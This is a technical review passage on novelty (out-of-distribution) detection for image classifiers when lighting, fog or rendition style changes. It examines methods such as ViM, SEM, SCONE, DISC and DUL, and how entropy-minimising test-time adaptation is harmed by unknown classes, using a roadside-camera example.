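Renditions might get high novelty scores only because they look less like the training photographs than the new objects do. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each image to its closest ImageNet photograph, using features from a network not trained on ImageNet. They then split the renditions and the new-class images into 100 groups each by distance. Energy, ViM and ReAct (a detector that caps unusually large feature values) picked out renditions from ordinary photographs more easily than they picked out new classes at the same distance. For softmax, the difference was not statistically clear.

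A small change to a photograph can make a novelty detector treat a familiar class as new. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a picture of an ostrich, one of the 1,000 training categories, and the classifier's confidence in "ostrich" went from almost 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, softmax, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored the picture as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. Afterwards, the figure was 95.3% for softmax, 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct. A gate based on ViM that blocks 75% of new content would admit the original picture and block the zoomed one. This is one hand-picked example, but it is consistent with the averages.

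Yang and colleagues also applied seven detectors to five networks with random parameters. Such networks have learned nothing and have no familiar content, so a sound detector should score about 50% whatever images it compares. The detectors did score near 50% on new-class images, but they gave heavily blurred photographs higher novelty scores than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs and renditions lower scores. Two other network designs gave much the same result, except with ViM on one of them. Blur and noise can therefore change a novelty score just through the way a network processes pixels. The experiment doesn't show how much of this effect survives training. Training clearly changes the pattern, since trained networks give renditions high novelty scores.

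### Why newer detectors looked better

ViM's good reputation, despite this sensitivity to appearance, is partly due to the choice of test images. When new content also comes from a new source, detecting the new source raises a detector's score. On OpenImage-O, an older set of new-class images from a different source than ImageNet, ViM has an AUROC of 88.9% and softmax 84.6%. On Yang and colleagues' set, where familiar and new images come from the same source, both have 79.8%. ASH-B, which simplifies the feature vector before scoring it, drops from 90.1% to 79.5%. Yang and colleagues found that ViM tends to flag images that look like textures and ASH-B tends to flag images that contain text.

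The remaining gains come from images that the classifier misreads. When the classifier labels familiar photographs correctly, softmax separates them from new ones at 86.9% and energy at 85.4%. When it labels them wrongly, softmax falls to 54.7% and energy to 62.4%. Energy's advantage here should count as an improvement for a gate that goes by class label, but it is a drawback for a learner that uses entropy minimisation, as with the misread van in the previous section.

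Softmax confidence does better when the task is to separate correctly classified images from all others, as the failure-based definition requires. It scores 80.8% with corrupted photographs and 76.1% with renditions, the highest of the nine detectors in both cases. It could therefore serve as the second check suggested in the previous section, even though it is a poor test of whether the content is new.

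### A wider comparison of detectors

Nine detectors are a small sample, but *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares nearly 40. It tests many of them in a "full-spectrum" setting, where familiar images under changed conditions still count as familiar. For ImageNet-1K, the familiar images are 45,000 ordinary photographs, 10,000 corrupted ones, all of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs in the same 1,000 categories. The paper divides the new content into "near" and "far" sets according to how hard it is for detectors to identify, so detectors do well on the far sets partly by definition.

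On near content, AUROC fell by more than ten points for most methods when the changed images were added to the pool. Softmax's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near content and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far content.

The 60.8% figure overstates how well the detector handles changed images. The AUROC of a mixed pool is the average of the AUROCs of its parts, weighted by their sizes. The familiar side has 45,000 ordinary images and 50,000 changed ones, including 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2. If softmax ranks 76.0% of pairs correctly for the ordinary images and 60.8% for the whole pool, it must rank only about 47% correctly for the changed ones. Yang and colleagues report almost the same figure for renditions, 48.0%, with different new classes and networks.

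MOS, which sorts images into broad groups before it picks a class, dropped the least, from 72.9% to 66.2% on near content. By the same arithmetic, it scored about 60% on the changed images. The SHE detector had the best near result, 69.7%, on a classifier trained on randomly altered copies of its photographs. With ordinary training, SHE reached 61.2%. This suggests that a classifier's training data can matter as much as the scoring formula.

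More recent work has not produced an obvious replacement. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) repeats the full-spectrum test on ImageNet with a new way of adjusting features before scoring. The new method performs about as well as others of its type, and the best of them is still a version of ASH, a 2022 method.

Anyone choosing a detector from published tables should check whether the test counts changed images as familiar or new. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also uses corrupted photographs and renditions, but counts them as images a detector should flag. That makes sense for a device that warns its operator about unreliable input. For an update gate, a high score on such a test counts against a detector, because every familiar image it flags is a false block.

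### Real light and a real camera

ImageNet-C adds fog and blur to images with software. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, instead varied the lighting and camera settings. They displayed 2,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet categories on a large screen in a dark room, then photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps switched on or off and with different shutter speeds, apertures and light sensitivities. This produced 202,000 images with known content.

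The changes made the classifiers much less accurate. ResNet-50, a standard network, labelled 86.3% of the original photographs correctly but only 32.2% of those taken with automatic exposure. With the best manual settings it reached 80.1%, but Baek and colleagues picked those settings using the test results, so a camera in use would not reliably find them. They also report that the images a model classified best sometimes looked washed out to people, so an engineer can't judge by eye which conditions are mild for the model.

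The detectors scored original photographs, images of textures (the new content) and the pictures taken in the dark room. Softmax, ViM and ODIN, a variant of softmax, clearly separated the originals from the textures. The scores of the dark-room pictures spread over the whole range between those two groups. At any threshold, the gate would admit some of these familiar pictures and block others.

Some of those blocks would be right, because a few combinations of settings destroyed the object's visible features, as the thickest fog does at the roadside. Baek and colleagues therefore judged detectors by whether they accept images that the classifier gets right and reject those that it gets wrong. Softmax, ODIN and ReAct did consistently better on this test than ASH and ViM. ViM had been the best of the five at detecting new classes on five other image sets, but it often scored pictures as familiar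 under settings where the classifier was almost always wrong.

ViM can thus err in both directions, flagging a recognisable ostrich in one experiment and accepting ruined photographs in another. An operator can't fix this by loosening the threshold, because that would also admit more of the ruined photographs.

A screen also gives off its own light, and a flat picture of a van casts no shadow when a lamp comes on. Baek and colleagues note this limit. Their results are better evidence about camera settings than about how dusk changes the way a solid object looks.

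### When the fog covers the deer as well

The comparisons so far alter only the familiar images, but fog at the roadside affects vans and deer alike. Zhao and colleagues tested this case by applying the same software corruptions to both familiar and new images, at the highest of five severity levels. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain very small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and from Tiny-ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C, which have 200 and 1,000 categories. The new content was photographs of house numbers for the two CIFAR sets and objects from outside the ImageNet-1K categories for the other two.

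The results are accuracies, meaning the share of images that a detector puts on the correct side. The "best threshold" rows use the most accurate of all possible thresholds, which requires knowing the right answers. The "automatic split" rows use K-means, which divides the scores into two clusters without labels, as an unattended gate would have to. When entropy is the score, an unsure prediction counts as a sign of new content. This is the same entropy that entropy minimisation reduces.

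| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, best threshold | 76.0% | 70.2% | 59.9% | 67.1% |
| Energy, best threshold | 75.4% | 68.8% | 60.5% | 65.4% |
| Entropy, automatic split | 70.2% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Energy, automatic split | 73.9% | 65.9% | 56.8% | 55.0% |

Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the proportions of the mixture. If nine in ten images show vehicles, a gate that admits everything is 90% accurate. Zhao and colleagues' main experiments put 100 familiar and 100 new images in each batch, so a constant guess would score 50%. Compared with that baseline, the best threshold helps modestly on the two CIFAR sets and slightly on Tiny-ImageNet-C. A gate with 60.5% accuracy makes 79 wrong decisions in a batch of 200, and reaching even that accuracy requires labels to choose the threshold.

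The ImageNet-C column is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues used batches of 64 there and do not separately state the mix of familiar and new images. Every accuracy in the column is a multiple of 1/240, which suggests that the figures were computed from only about 240 images. With so few, chance alone could move 67% by six points in either direction. The paper also reports an AUROC of 49.6% for the unadapted model on ImageNet-C, which is hard to reconcile with 67% accuracy on a balanced mixture. If there were two familiar images for every new one, a gate that admitted everything would also score 67%. This table is therefore not enough to conclude that detection is easier on ImageNet-C than on Tiny-ImageNet-C.

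For the unadapted models, AUROC falls as the number of familiar categories grows, from 77.9% on CIFAR-10-C to 60.6% on CIFAR-100-C, 53.8% on Tiny-ImageNet-C and 49.6% on ImageNet-C. The new content is also harder to detect in the two larger sets, because one kind of object resembles another more than a house number resembles a dog or a truck. The table doesn't show how much each of these causes contributes. A roadside camera has only four categories, which helps, but a deer looks more like a vehicle on a road than a house number looks like a truck.

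Zhao and colleagues use these errors to argue for a different way of updating the model, which a later section takes up.

### Do large vision-language models solve the problem?

Most of the classifiers above learned from one fixed collection of labelled photographs. CLIP, a model released by OpenAI in 2021, learned from a very large number of captioned images. It can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the categories. Its training data included drawings, poor photographs and bad weather, so changed conditions might affect its scores less.

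Early results partly supported that hope. Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same design. CLIP was substantially better on far content, with or without changed images in the pool, but results on near content were mixed. DINOv2, a Meta model that learned from images without labels or captions, beat the ordinary classifier in every comparison once the researchers added a simple classification layer. But they had only two simple detectors that worked with CLIP, and they considered it too early to draw a conclusion.

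Detectors built for CLIP have done worse in later tests. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that their performance drops significantly under covariate shift. In medicine, this shift may come from a different scanner or group of patients. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets up a full-spectrum benchmark for medical vision-language models.

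*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test close to the gate's task. Its familiar categories appear only in changed forms, such as renditions, sketches and hard-to-classify photographs, while the new categories appear as ordinary ImageNet photographs. The existing detectors it compares, including several designed for CLIP, have AUROCs between 49.8% and 69.0%, so even the best would rank nearly a third of pairs of one familiar and one new image in the wrong order. MCM, which applies softmax to the similarity between an image and each category name, reaches 66.3%. That is well above the 48.0% that Yang and colleagues found for softmax on renditions, but the two tests use different images, so the gap can't be attributed to CLIP alone.

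The paper's own detector, which checks whether an object's parts fit together, reaches about 80% in the same test. It processes roughly one image per second, compared with 89 for MCM. A faster version processes 85 images per second, but its AUROC is 68.3%, slightly below that of the best existing detector.

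## Can a detector be made to ignore appearance and react only to content?

Standard detectors can wrongly flag a van at dusk as something new because their scores mix how unusual the content is with how unusual the picture looks. If a second score measured only how unusual the picture looks, a gate could subtract it from the first. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) introduces a detector called SEM based on this idea.

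### Subtracting the appearance

Suppose the feature vector a has one part, a_s, that depends only on content and another, a_n, that depends only on appearance. SEM assumes that the two are independent, so the probability density of a feature vector in the training data is

p(a) = p(a_s) p(a_n).

Dividing by p(a_n) and taking logarithms gives

log p(a_s) = log p(a) − log p(a_n).

The appearance cancels out, so the detector does not need to isolate the content. SEM is high for familiar content, so a gate would use the negative of SEM as the novelty score. The table shows the effect with made-up densities for the roadside camera.

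| Image | p(a_s) | p(a_n) | p(a) | Novelty from p(a) alone | Novelty after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van, clear day | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Van, fog | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Deer, clear day | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| Deer, fog | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 6.9 |

SEM estimates p(a) from features near the end of the network, which reflect both content and appearance. For a_n it uses the average and spread of each feature map in the first layer, because earlier research had linked these numbers to image style. It fits a mixture of bell curves to each set of features. Extra training then makes the first-layer numbers of real training images more typical and those of artificially blended images less typical.

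The cancellation works only if content and appearance are independent. Otherwise, p(a)/p(a_n) is the probability of the content given the appearance. Suppose the training photographs include dull days but show motorcycles only in sunshine. A motorcycle is then common overall but almost impossible given dull light, so SEM treats a motorcycle on a dull day as new. Collecting photographs of every vehicle type in every available kind of weather would help, but the makers can't do that for weather they have never seen.

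Fog also has to change both estimates by the same amount. If the later layers have already filtered out some of the fog, it might lower log p(a) by 2 and log p(a_n) by 5. The subtraction then gives the gate a novelty score 3 points lower for a deer in fog than for the same deer on a clear day.

### What the subtraction achieved

Yang, Zhou and Liu tested SEM on handwritten digits, small photographs of objects and chest X-rays. In each test, the familiar images included changed ones, such as photographed house numbers for the digits and X-rays from other hospitals. They split the new content into "near" and "far" sets by how closely it resembles the training data. The table gives the AUROC for telling all the familiar images, including the changed ones, from the new content.

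| Test | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, near | 36.1% | 31.6% | 69.8% | 88.5% |
| Digits, far | 54.9% | 54.2% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Objects, near | 71.5% | 65.9% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Objects, far | 72.3% | 67.0% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| Chest X-rays, near | 21.7% | 45.5% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| Chest X-rays, far | 29.7% | 53.2% | 82.4% | 81.7% |

The X-ray result on near content is striking, but the test used only 375 changed familiar images, all from patients with COVID-19. The new content was CT scans and X-rays of bones, which should be easier to recognise as new than a different chest disease. For ordinary objects, the closest case to a roadside camera, the gain on near content is about three points.

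Much of the gain may come from the better model of the late features rather than from the subtraction. On near content in the digits test, p(a) alone reached 87.3%, and subtracting the appearance score raised that to only 88.5%, so the better model accounts for most of the lead over Mahalanobis distance. On far content the subtraction helped more, raising the result from 60.8% to 69.7%, but the appearance score alone reached 72.6%.

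Subtraction also makes detection worse when conditions have not changed. When the familiar images were only ordinary digits, energy scored 99.9% at separating them from pictures of textures, while SEM scored 77.3%. The appearance score alone reached at least 99.8% on each of the six sets of new images, so a detector could do well on that older test without recognising any content.

SEM can also fail badly at a particular threshold. In the objects test, a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pool also accepted 99.7% of the handwritten digits, which were new content in that test. Softmax accepted 93.5% of the digits, so neither would have worked as a gate.

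### Learning from the mixture on the road

SEM has to infer the effect of fog from training photographs that may contain none. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, instead train on unlabelled images from the place where the system works. They treat these images as an unsorted mixture of ordinary familiar images, changed familiar images and new content. In their example of a driving system, cars in snow are changed familiar content and a deer is new content.

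Their method, SCONE, trains the classifier and the detector together, using the energy score E from the previous section. An image counts as new if its energy is above zero. Let x̃ᵢ be the m unlabelled images and (xⱼ, yⱼ) the n labelled training images, and let 1{·} equal 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. SCONE then solves

minimise (1/m) Σᵢ 1{E(x̃ᵢ) ≤ 0}

subject to (1/n) Σⱼ 1{E(xⱼ) ≥ η} ≤ β

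and (1/n) Σⱼ 1{ŷ(xⱼ) ≠ yⱼ} ≤ τ.

The first line maximises the number of unlabelled images flagged, including the vans in fog. The second requires all but a share β of the training images to have energy below η, a negative number that acts as a safety margin. The third limits how often the classifier's prediction ŷ is wrong on labelled images. Counts like these are hard to optimise, so Bai and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations.

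The margin matters because the first line pulls vans in fog towards "new". With η = 0, as in the earlier method WOODS, the boundary can sit right next to the clear-day vans and leave the foggy ones outside. With η = −10, the network has to move the clear-day vans far onto the familiar side of the boundary. If a foggy van has similar features, and the network's output can't change abruptly between similar features, the foggy van also moves towards the familiar side.

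Bai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using house numbers as new content and random noise as changed conditions. Half of the unlabelled mixture was familiar images with noise added, and a tenth was house numbers. The last column uses a threshold that admits 95% of ordinary familiar images.

| Margin η | Accuracy on noisy familiar images | New images admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.8% | 2.1% |
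| −2 | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| −10 | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| −20 | 84.6% | 19.0% |

The plain classifier had 75.1% accuracy on the noisy images and, using its energy score, it admitted 35.6% of the house numbers. Training without a margin made detection much better and classification much worse. With a margin of −10, both were better than with the plain classifier. Changing the margin to −20 nearly doubled the false admissions without improving accuracy. On a larger test with 100 ImageNet categories, adding SCONE's margin raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.5% to 65.3%, but it also raised the share of new images admitted from 10.5% to 27.1%.

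Bai and colleagues measured how well the classifier labels noisy familiar images, but did not report how many of them the detector rejects. This false-block rate is the most important number for a gate. Their plots show the energies of noisy and ordinary images moving closer together, which is encouraging but does not establish the rate.

Their theory doesn't fill the gap. It covers two classes and assumes that every changed image has features within a distance δ of a training image of the same class. If the difference between the two logits changes by at most L per unit of distance, and all training images satisfy the constraints, then a margin of η < −ln 2 − Lδ/2 guarantees that the classifier labels every changed image correctly and that the detector accepts it. But the setup fixes the two logits at u and −u, so the energy is −ln(eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ), which is never above −0.69. The guarantee of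 acceptance is therefore trivial, because every possible input, including the deer, has energy below zero and is accepted.

SCONE also needs images from the new conditions before it can train, and the experiments used the same source of new content for training and testing. An operator could retrain the camera after a week of fog, but the gate would not have the benefit of that training on the first foggy morning.

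### Naming the change instead of scoring it

A gate may be able to identify which kind of change has occurred instead of relying on a single novelty score. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, so that an operator can clean up one kind of image, discard another and retrain on a third. Their method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images.

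DISC adds several amounts of noise to an image and uses the diffusion model to clean up each noisy copy. It then compares each copy with its cleaned version in several ways, including pixel differences, local structure, similarity measured by another network, and patterns of texture and fine detail. With N noise levels and M comparisons, every image gets a list of N × M numbers. A van in fog and a deer might have equally large pixel differences overall, but those differences might be spread differently across noise levels, or the model might restore different textures.

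A single score loses information. Suppose deer and vans in fog both score 0.6. A stream of 90 foggy vans and 10 deer then gives the same scores as a stream of 10 foggy vans and 90 deer. Jaziri and colleagues prove more generally that if different inputs can share a score, there are two different input distributions, both unlike the training data, that produce the same score distribution as the training data.

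The proof doesn't show that many measurements, as in DISC, work better than one score, so the case for them has to come from experiments. The proof doesn't depend on the score being one number, so it applies equally to a list of numbers, if different images can share the same list. It also doesn't rule out a good gate based on one score. A score of 1 for every deer and 0 for every vehicle would be perfect for the camera, even though it wouldn't distinguish fog from a new lens.

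Jaziri and colleagues used five kinds of changed data in each test and measured how often a method named the right one. For CIFAR-10, three kinds were pictures that had been mirrored, had 20% of their pixels blacked out, or had small changes computed to fool a classifier. The other two were pictures of butterflies and handwritten digits. "Clustering" means grouping without labels, and "trained" means a small network had seen labelled examples of each kind.

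| Method | CIFAR-10, clustering | CIFAR-10, trained | ImageNet, clustering | ImageNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 41.6% | 43.1% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.4% | 49.6% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| All standard scores together | 49.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% | 33.7% |
| DISC | 51.2% | 71.3% | 47.8% | 62.0% |

Guessing among five equally common kinds would be right 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, combining the standard scores worked as well as DISC, within the variation between runs, but DISC was clearly better on ImageNet.

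These figures don't directly measure gate errors. Confusing a mirrored picture with a partly blacked-out one does no harm, because both show familiar content, but mistaking a mirrored picture for a butterfly is a false block. If the trained version of DISC names the right kind 71% of the time on CIFAR-10, its accuracy at separating familiar from new content could be anywhere from 71% to 100%.

The trained version also needs labelled examples of each change, and the clustering version must be given the number of kinds of change. The crew has neither when it fits an untested lens. DISC is slower than a standard score too, because it runs the diffusion model at several noise levels for every image.

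### Does better detection make the classifier worse?

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Best of Both Worlds* that the damage WOODS did to the classifier on noisy images is a sign of a deeper conflict rather than a flaw in one method. They call this conflict the "sensitive-robust dilemma". A detector should have low confidence on new content and a classifier should have high confidence on familiar content in fog, but many systems use the same probabilities for both.

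Their theorem covers detectors that use the softmax probabilities. Many of these train on extra images of other things, called outliers, for which the classifier should give every class the same probability. The detection loss ℓ measures how far it falls short. With K classes, ℓ is the average of −ln pₖ over the classes. It reaches its minimum, ln K, when all probabilities are equal. For any classifier f in the chosen family of models,

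loss on changed familiar images ≥ c − E_new[√(2(ℓ − ln K))] − 2d.

The left side is the average of −ln p for the correct class, E_new is the average over the new content met in use, and d is a distance between the changed familiar images and the new ones. The constant c depends on the data and the family of models but not on f. As the detector improves by this measure, ℓ falls towards ln K, the square root shrinks and the lower bound rises.

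In the proof, a low detection loss means that the classifier gives nearly equal probabilities to "van", "car", "lorry" and "motorcycle" for an image of a deer. If the models in the family can't give very different outputs for deer and foggy vans, the classifier must also give nearly equal probabilities for a foggy van. But a foggy van has one correct label, so nearly equal probabilities mean a high classification loss.

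Suppose there are four classes, the labels are certain, and the family includes a model that gives every class equal probability on every input. Then c is 0.5. Let d be 0.1. If the classifier gives each vehicle type 25% for every deer, the square root is zero and the loss on vehicles in fog must be at least 0.3. If it gives 40% to "van" and 20% to each of the others, the square root is 0.32 and the bound falls just below zero, so it no longer restricts the loss.

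Even the strongest version of this bound allows a classifier that makes no mistakes. A classifier that always gives the correct vehicle a probability of 60% labels every image correctly, and its loss of 0.51 satisfies any bound the theorem can produce in this example. The theorem therefore limits confidence more than accuracy. Low confidence is still a problem for a softmax gate, because it would make the gate block a foggy van.

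### How far apart are a foggy van and a deer?

Whether the bound is useful depends on the distance d. For each pair of models in the family, we calculate how much their predictions differ on average for foggy vehicles, minus how much they differ for deer, and d is the largest result. If two models agree about every deer but disagree completely about every foggy vehicle, d is 1 and the bound is useless. A rigid family contains no such pair, so d stays small and the conflict is real.

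Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that d is limited in practice, because new content can be almost anything and some of it will look much like familiar content. They support this with pairs of similar pictures but don't measure d. A large network can have enough freedom to treat two pictures differently even when they look alike to a person. The theorem shows how a conflict can arise, but measuring how serious it is requires experiments.

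In their main experiments, familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or 200 ImageNet categories, and the change of conditions was random noise. Each cell gives the accuracy on noisy familiar images, then the share of new images admitted when the threshold admits 95% of ordinary familiar ones. DUL is their proposed remedy.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax score | 87.4% / 42.0% | 56.0% / 74.6% | 74.8% / 58.2% |
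| Equal probabilities on outliers | 72.6% / 6.6% | 45.5% / 22.3% | 74.8% / 53.6% |
| High energy on outliers | 79.0% / 3.6% | 48.1% / 13.5% | 73.3% / 59.7% |
| DUL | 88.0% / 5.9% | 56.3% / 12.5% | 75.6% / 49.1% |

The conflict is strong on both CIFAR sets. It almost vanishes on ImageNet-200, but outlier training also did little for detection there, so that test is weak evidence either way. SCONE reached only 78.8% accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images in this comparison, but it was at a slight disadvantage because Zhang, Feng and colleagues did not give it the changed familiar images that its design relies on.

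The increase in error also depends on the type of corruption. In a repeat of the CIFAR-10 test with 15 kinds of corruption, training the classifier to give all classes equal probability on outliers raised the error only from 9.6% to 11.4% in fog, but from 42.4% to 82.0% with an effect like frosted glass. With altered contrast, the error fell slightly. Such training might therefore add little error on a foggy road but much more when the camera lens is scratched.

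A designer can also get part of the benefit with little increase in error. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with the energy method, a very small weight on the outlier term cut the share of new images admitted from 20.6% to 14.7% and left the error on noisy images at about 9.5%. The largest weight cut that share to 6.1% but raised the error to 24.4%.

The theorem applies only to softmax detectors, although the researchers give a less formal argument that energy training also makes predictions more even. They say their analysis doesn't directly apply to detectors with a separate output. Changing the scores after training harms the classifier less. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, several methods that do this left average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images about the same.

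### Two kinds of doubt

Decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL) gives the detector a signal other than the class probabilities. The network outputs a positive number for each class, which works roughly like an amount of evidence. The classifier uses the proportions of these numbers, while the detector uses how strongly the evidence supports those proportions.

Suppose the outputs for "van", "lorry", "car" and "motorcycle" are 60, 20, 10 and 10 for one image and 6, 2, 1 and 1 for another. Both images have a 60% probability of being a van. Under the Dirichlet distribution that DUL uses, the standard deviation of that 60% is about 5 percentage points for the first image and 15 for the second. The second image is therefore more novel by this measure, even though the classifier is equally confident about both.

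DUL starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it on labelled images and outliers. For each outlier, it raises this second kind of uncertainty, h, by penalising

max(0, h₀ + m − h),

where h₀ is the value before fine-tuning and m is the required increase. At the same time it tries to keep the class probabilities where they were. The ideal version holds their entropy exactly constant, and the practical one adds a penalty for changing the probabilities.

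On CIFAR-10, this gave the classifier 88.0% accuracy on noisy images, while the detector admitted 5.9% of new images. Adding the same restriction to energy training raised accuracy from 79.0% to 87.5% and admissions from 3.6% to 6.2%. Adding it to training for equal probabilities also restored accuracy, but admissions rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. This fits the theorem well, because a detector that works by making probabilities equal has little effect when the probabilities aren't allowed to change.

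The conflict came from using one set of probabilities for two purposes, which DUL doesn't do. The theorem's inequality still holds for DUL's class probabilities, but it constrains them little because DUL doesn't try to make them equal on new content, so ℓ can stay high.

An update gate that uses the new score can still have the original problem, though. If the network can't separate foggy vans from deer, raising h for deer will raise it for foggy vans too. Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured h on familiar CIFAR-10 images with increasing noise. With DUL, it rose from −21.2 on clean images to −14.6 on the noisiest, and without the DUL restriction, from −21.3 to −12.9. They count high h on changed images as a success because the classifier's overall uncertainty stays low, but a gate that blocks images with high h would wrongly block many of these images. They don't report how many it would reject,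 so although DUL protects the classifier from its detector, its value as a gate is still unproven.

### Comparing inputs under the same weather

Newer papers disagree on whether a detector should ignore appearance. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag covariate shift because it can make predictions unreliable. That suits a detector that warns of unreliable predictions, but not one that decides what a continual learner may learn from.

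*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) is much closer to the roadside problem. Familiar and new images arrive together in small batches, and the same changing weather affects both. Detectors that rely on the training distribution fall to an AUROC of about 50% under these conditions. The paper's method uses two reference points, called prototypes, to follow the direction that separates familiar from new inputs as conditions change. At a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images, the paper reports that this method cuts the share of new images admitted by 40.15 percentage points on shifted ImageNet-based data and 19.06 points on clean data.

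Comparing images from the same moment can help a detector ignore appearance. Suppose one feature averages 0 for vehicles and 3 for deer on clear days, and fog adds 4 to both. A fixed threshold of 1.5 would then block the vehicles as well as the deer, because their averages are now 4 and 7. A threshold halfway between the two current averages, at 5.5, still separates them.

This only works if the stream contains both groups and the gate can identify each one. On a foggy morning with no deer, the two most distinct groups might be cars at 3.5 and lorries at 4.5, and a threshold of 4 would block every lorry.

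## Does sorting the inputs first protect a model that adapts as it runs?

A gate that lets some deer through may still be good enough if the camera learns little from them. A frozen classifier can't settle that, so researchers have let models adapt on mixed streams of familiar and unknown images and measured what the updates did. Most of these experiments build on TENT, a 2021 method that adapts a trained classifier by entropy minimisation. Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, write the objective for a batch B of unlabelled images as

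minimise (1/|B|) Σ H(p(x)) − λ H(p̄),

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, H is the entropy and p̄ is the average of those lists over the batch. The first term makes each prediction more confident. The second keeps predictions varied across the batch, because otherwise the model could reach zero entropy by calling everything a van.

TENT changes very few numbers. Many networks normalise each feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, then multiplying by a scale and adding a shift. TENT takes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch and trains only the scales and shifts. A simpler method, BN Adapt (for "batch normalisation"), also uses the batch's mean and standard deviation but trains nothing.

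### What the updates do to a van, a car and a deer

Take a classifier with two classes, "van" and "car", and let d be the logit for "van" minus the logit for "car". The probability of "van" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and a small step that lowers the entropy changes d by

η d p(1 − p),

where η is the step size. The correct label appears nowhere in this formula. The step simply moves d further from zero, on whichever side it already lies.

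Suppose the model receives three images taken in fog: a van with d = 0.4, a car with d = −0.4 and a deer with d = 1.5. It gives the van a 60% chance of being a van, the car a 60% chance of being a car and the deer an 82% chance of being a van. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the model has one adjustable number, a shift b added to every d, that η is 1 and that the second term of the objective is left out. The van contributes +0.096 to the change in b and the car contributes −0.096, so without the deer b stays at zero. The deer contributes +0.224, and averaging over the three images raises b to 0.075.

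If the same three images keep arriving, b reaches 0.49 after five updates. The model then gives the deer an 88% chance of being a van. It gives the car a 52% chance of being a van, and from then on each update on the car reinforces the mistake. A real model would adjust its scales too, and the second term of the objective would slow the drift, but updates on the deer would still change parameters that the car's prediction depends on.

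Gao and colleagues find that unknown classes also do harm by skewing the normalisation. Take the earlier feature that averages 0 for vehicles and 3 for deer, with fog adding 4 to both. In a batch of foggy vehicles the mean is 4, and subtracting it returns the vehicles to an average of 0, which is what the later layers were trained on. If half the batch is deer, the mean is 5.5 and the vehicles average −1.5 after subtraction. If one image in ten is a deer, they average −0.3.

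### How much damage unknown classes cause

Gao and colleagues used the corrupted mixtures from the detector tests described earlier, with images of house numbers from SVHN as the new content for the two CIFAR sets. They ran the model on 15 kinds of corruption in turn, without ever resetting it to its original parameters. Zhao and colleagues later ran the same methods on ImageNet-C. Each cell gives the accuracy on familiar images, then the AUROC for telling unknown images from familiar ones.

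| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% / 77.9% | 53.3% / 60.6% | 22.3% / 53.8% | 28.2% / 49.6% |
| BN Adapt | 84.2% / 80.4% | 57.2% / 72.5% | 37.0% / 61.1% | 43.6% / 55.9% |
| TENT | 79.4% / 65.4% | 54.7% / 65.0% | 29.0% / 49.8% | 45.8% / 51.3% |

On CIFAR-10-C, TENT makes the model worse at both labelling familiar images and detecting unknown ones than it was without adaptation. On the other sets, TENT raises accuracy above the unadapted level. But BN Adapt, which trains nothing, has higher accuracy than TENT on every set except ImageNet-C and higher AUROC on all four, so it is the main baseline for judging a gate. A gate that only brings TENT back up to BN Adapt's level prevents damage, but the operator could get the same result by switching the updates off.

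The AUROC in these tests comes from the adapting model's energy score. It measures how well that score still separates new inputs from familiar ones when the model makes its predictions, not how well a gate sorted the inputs beforehand.

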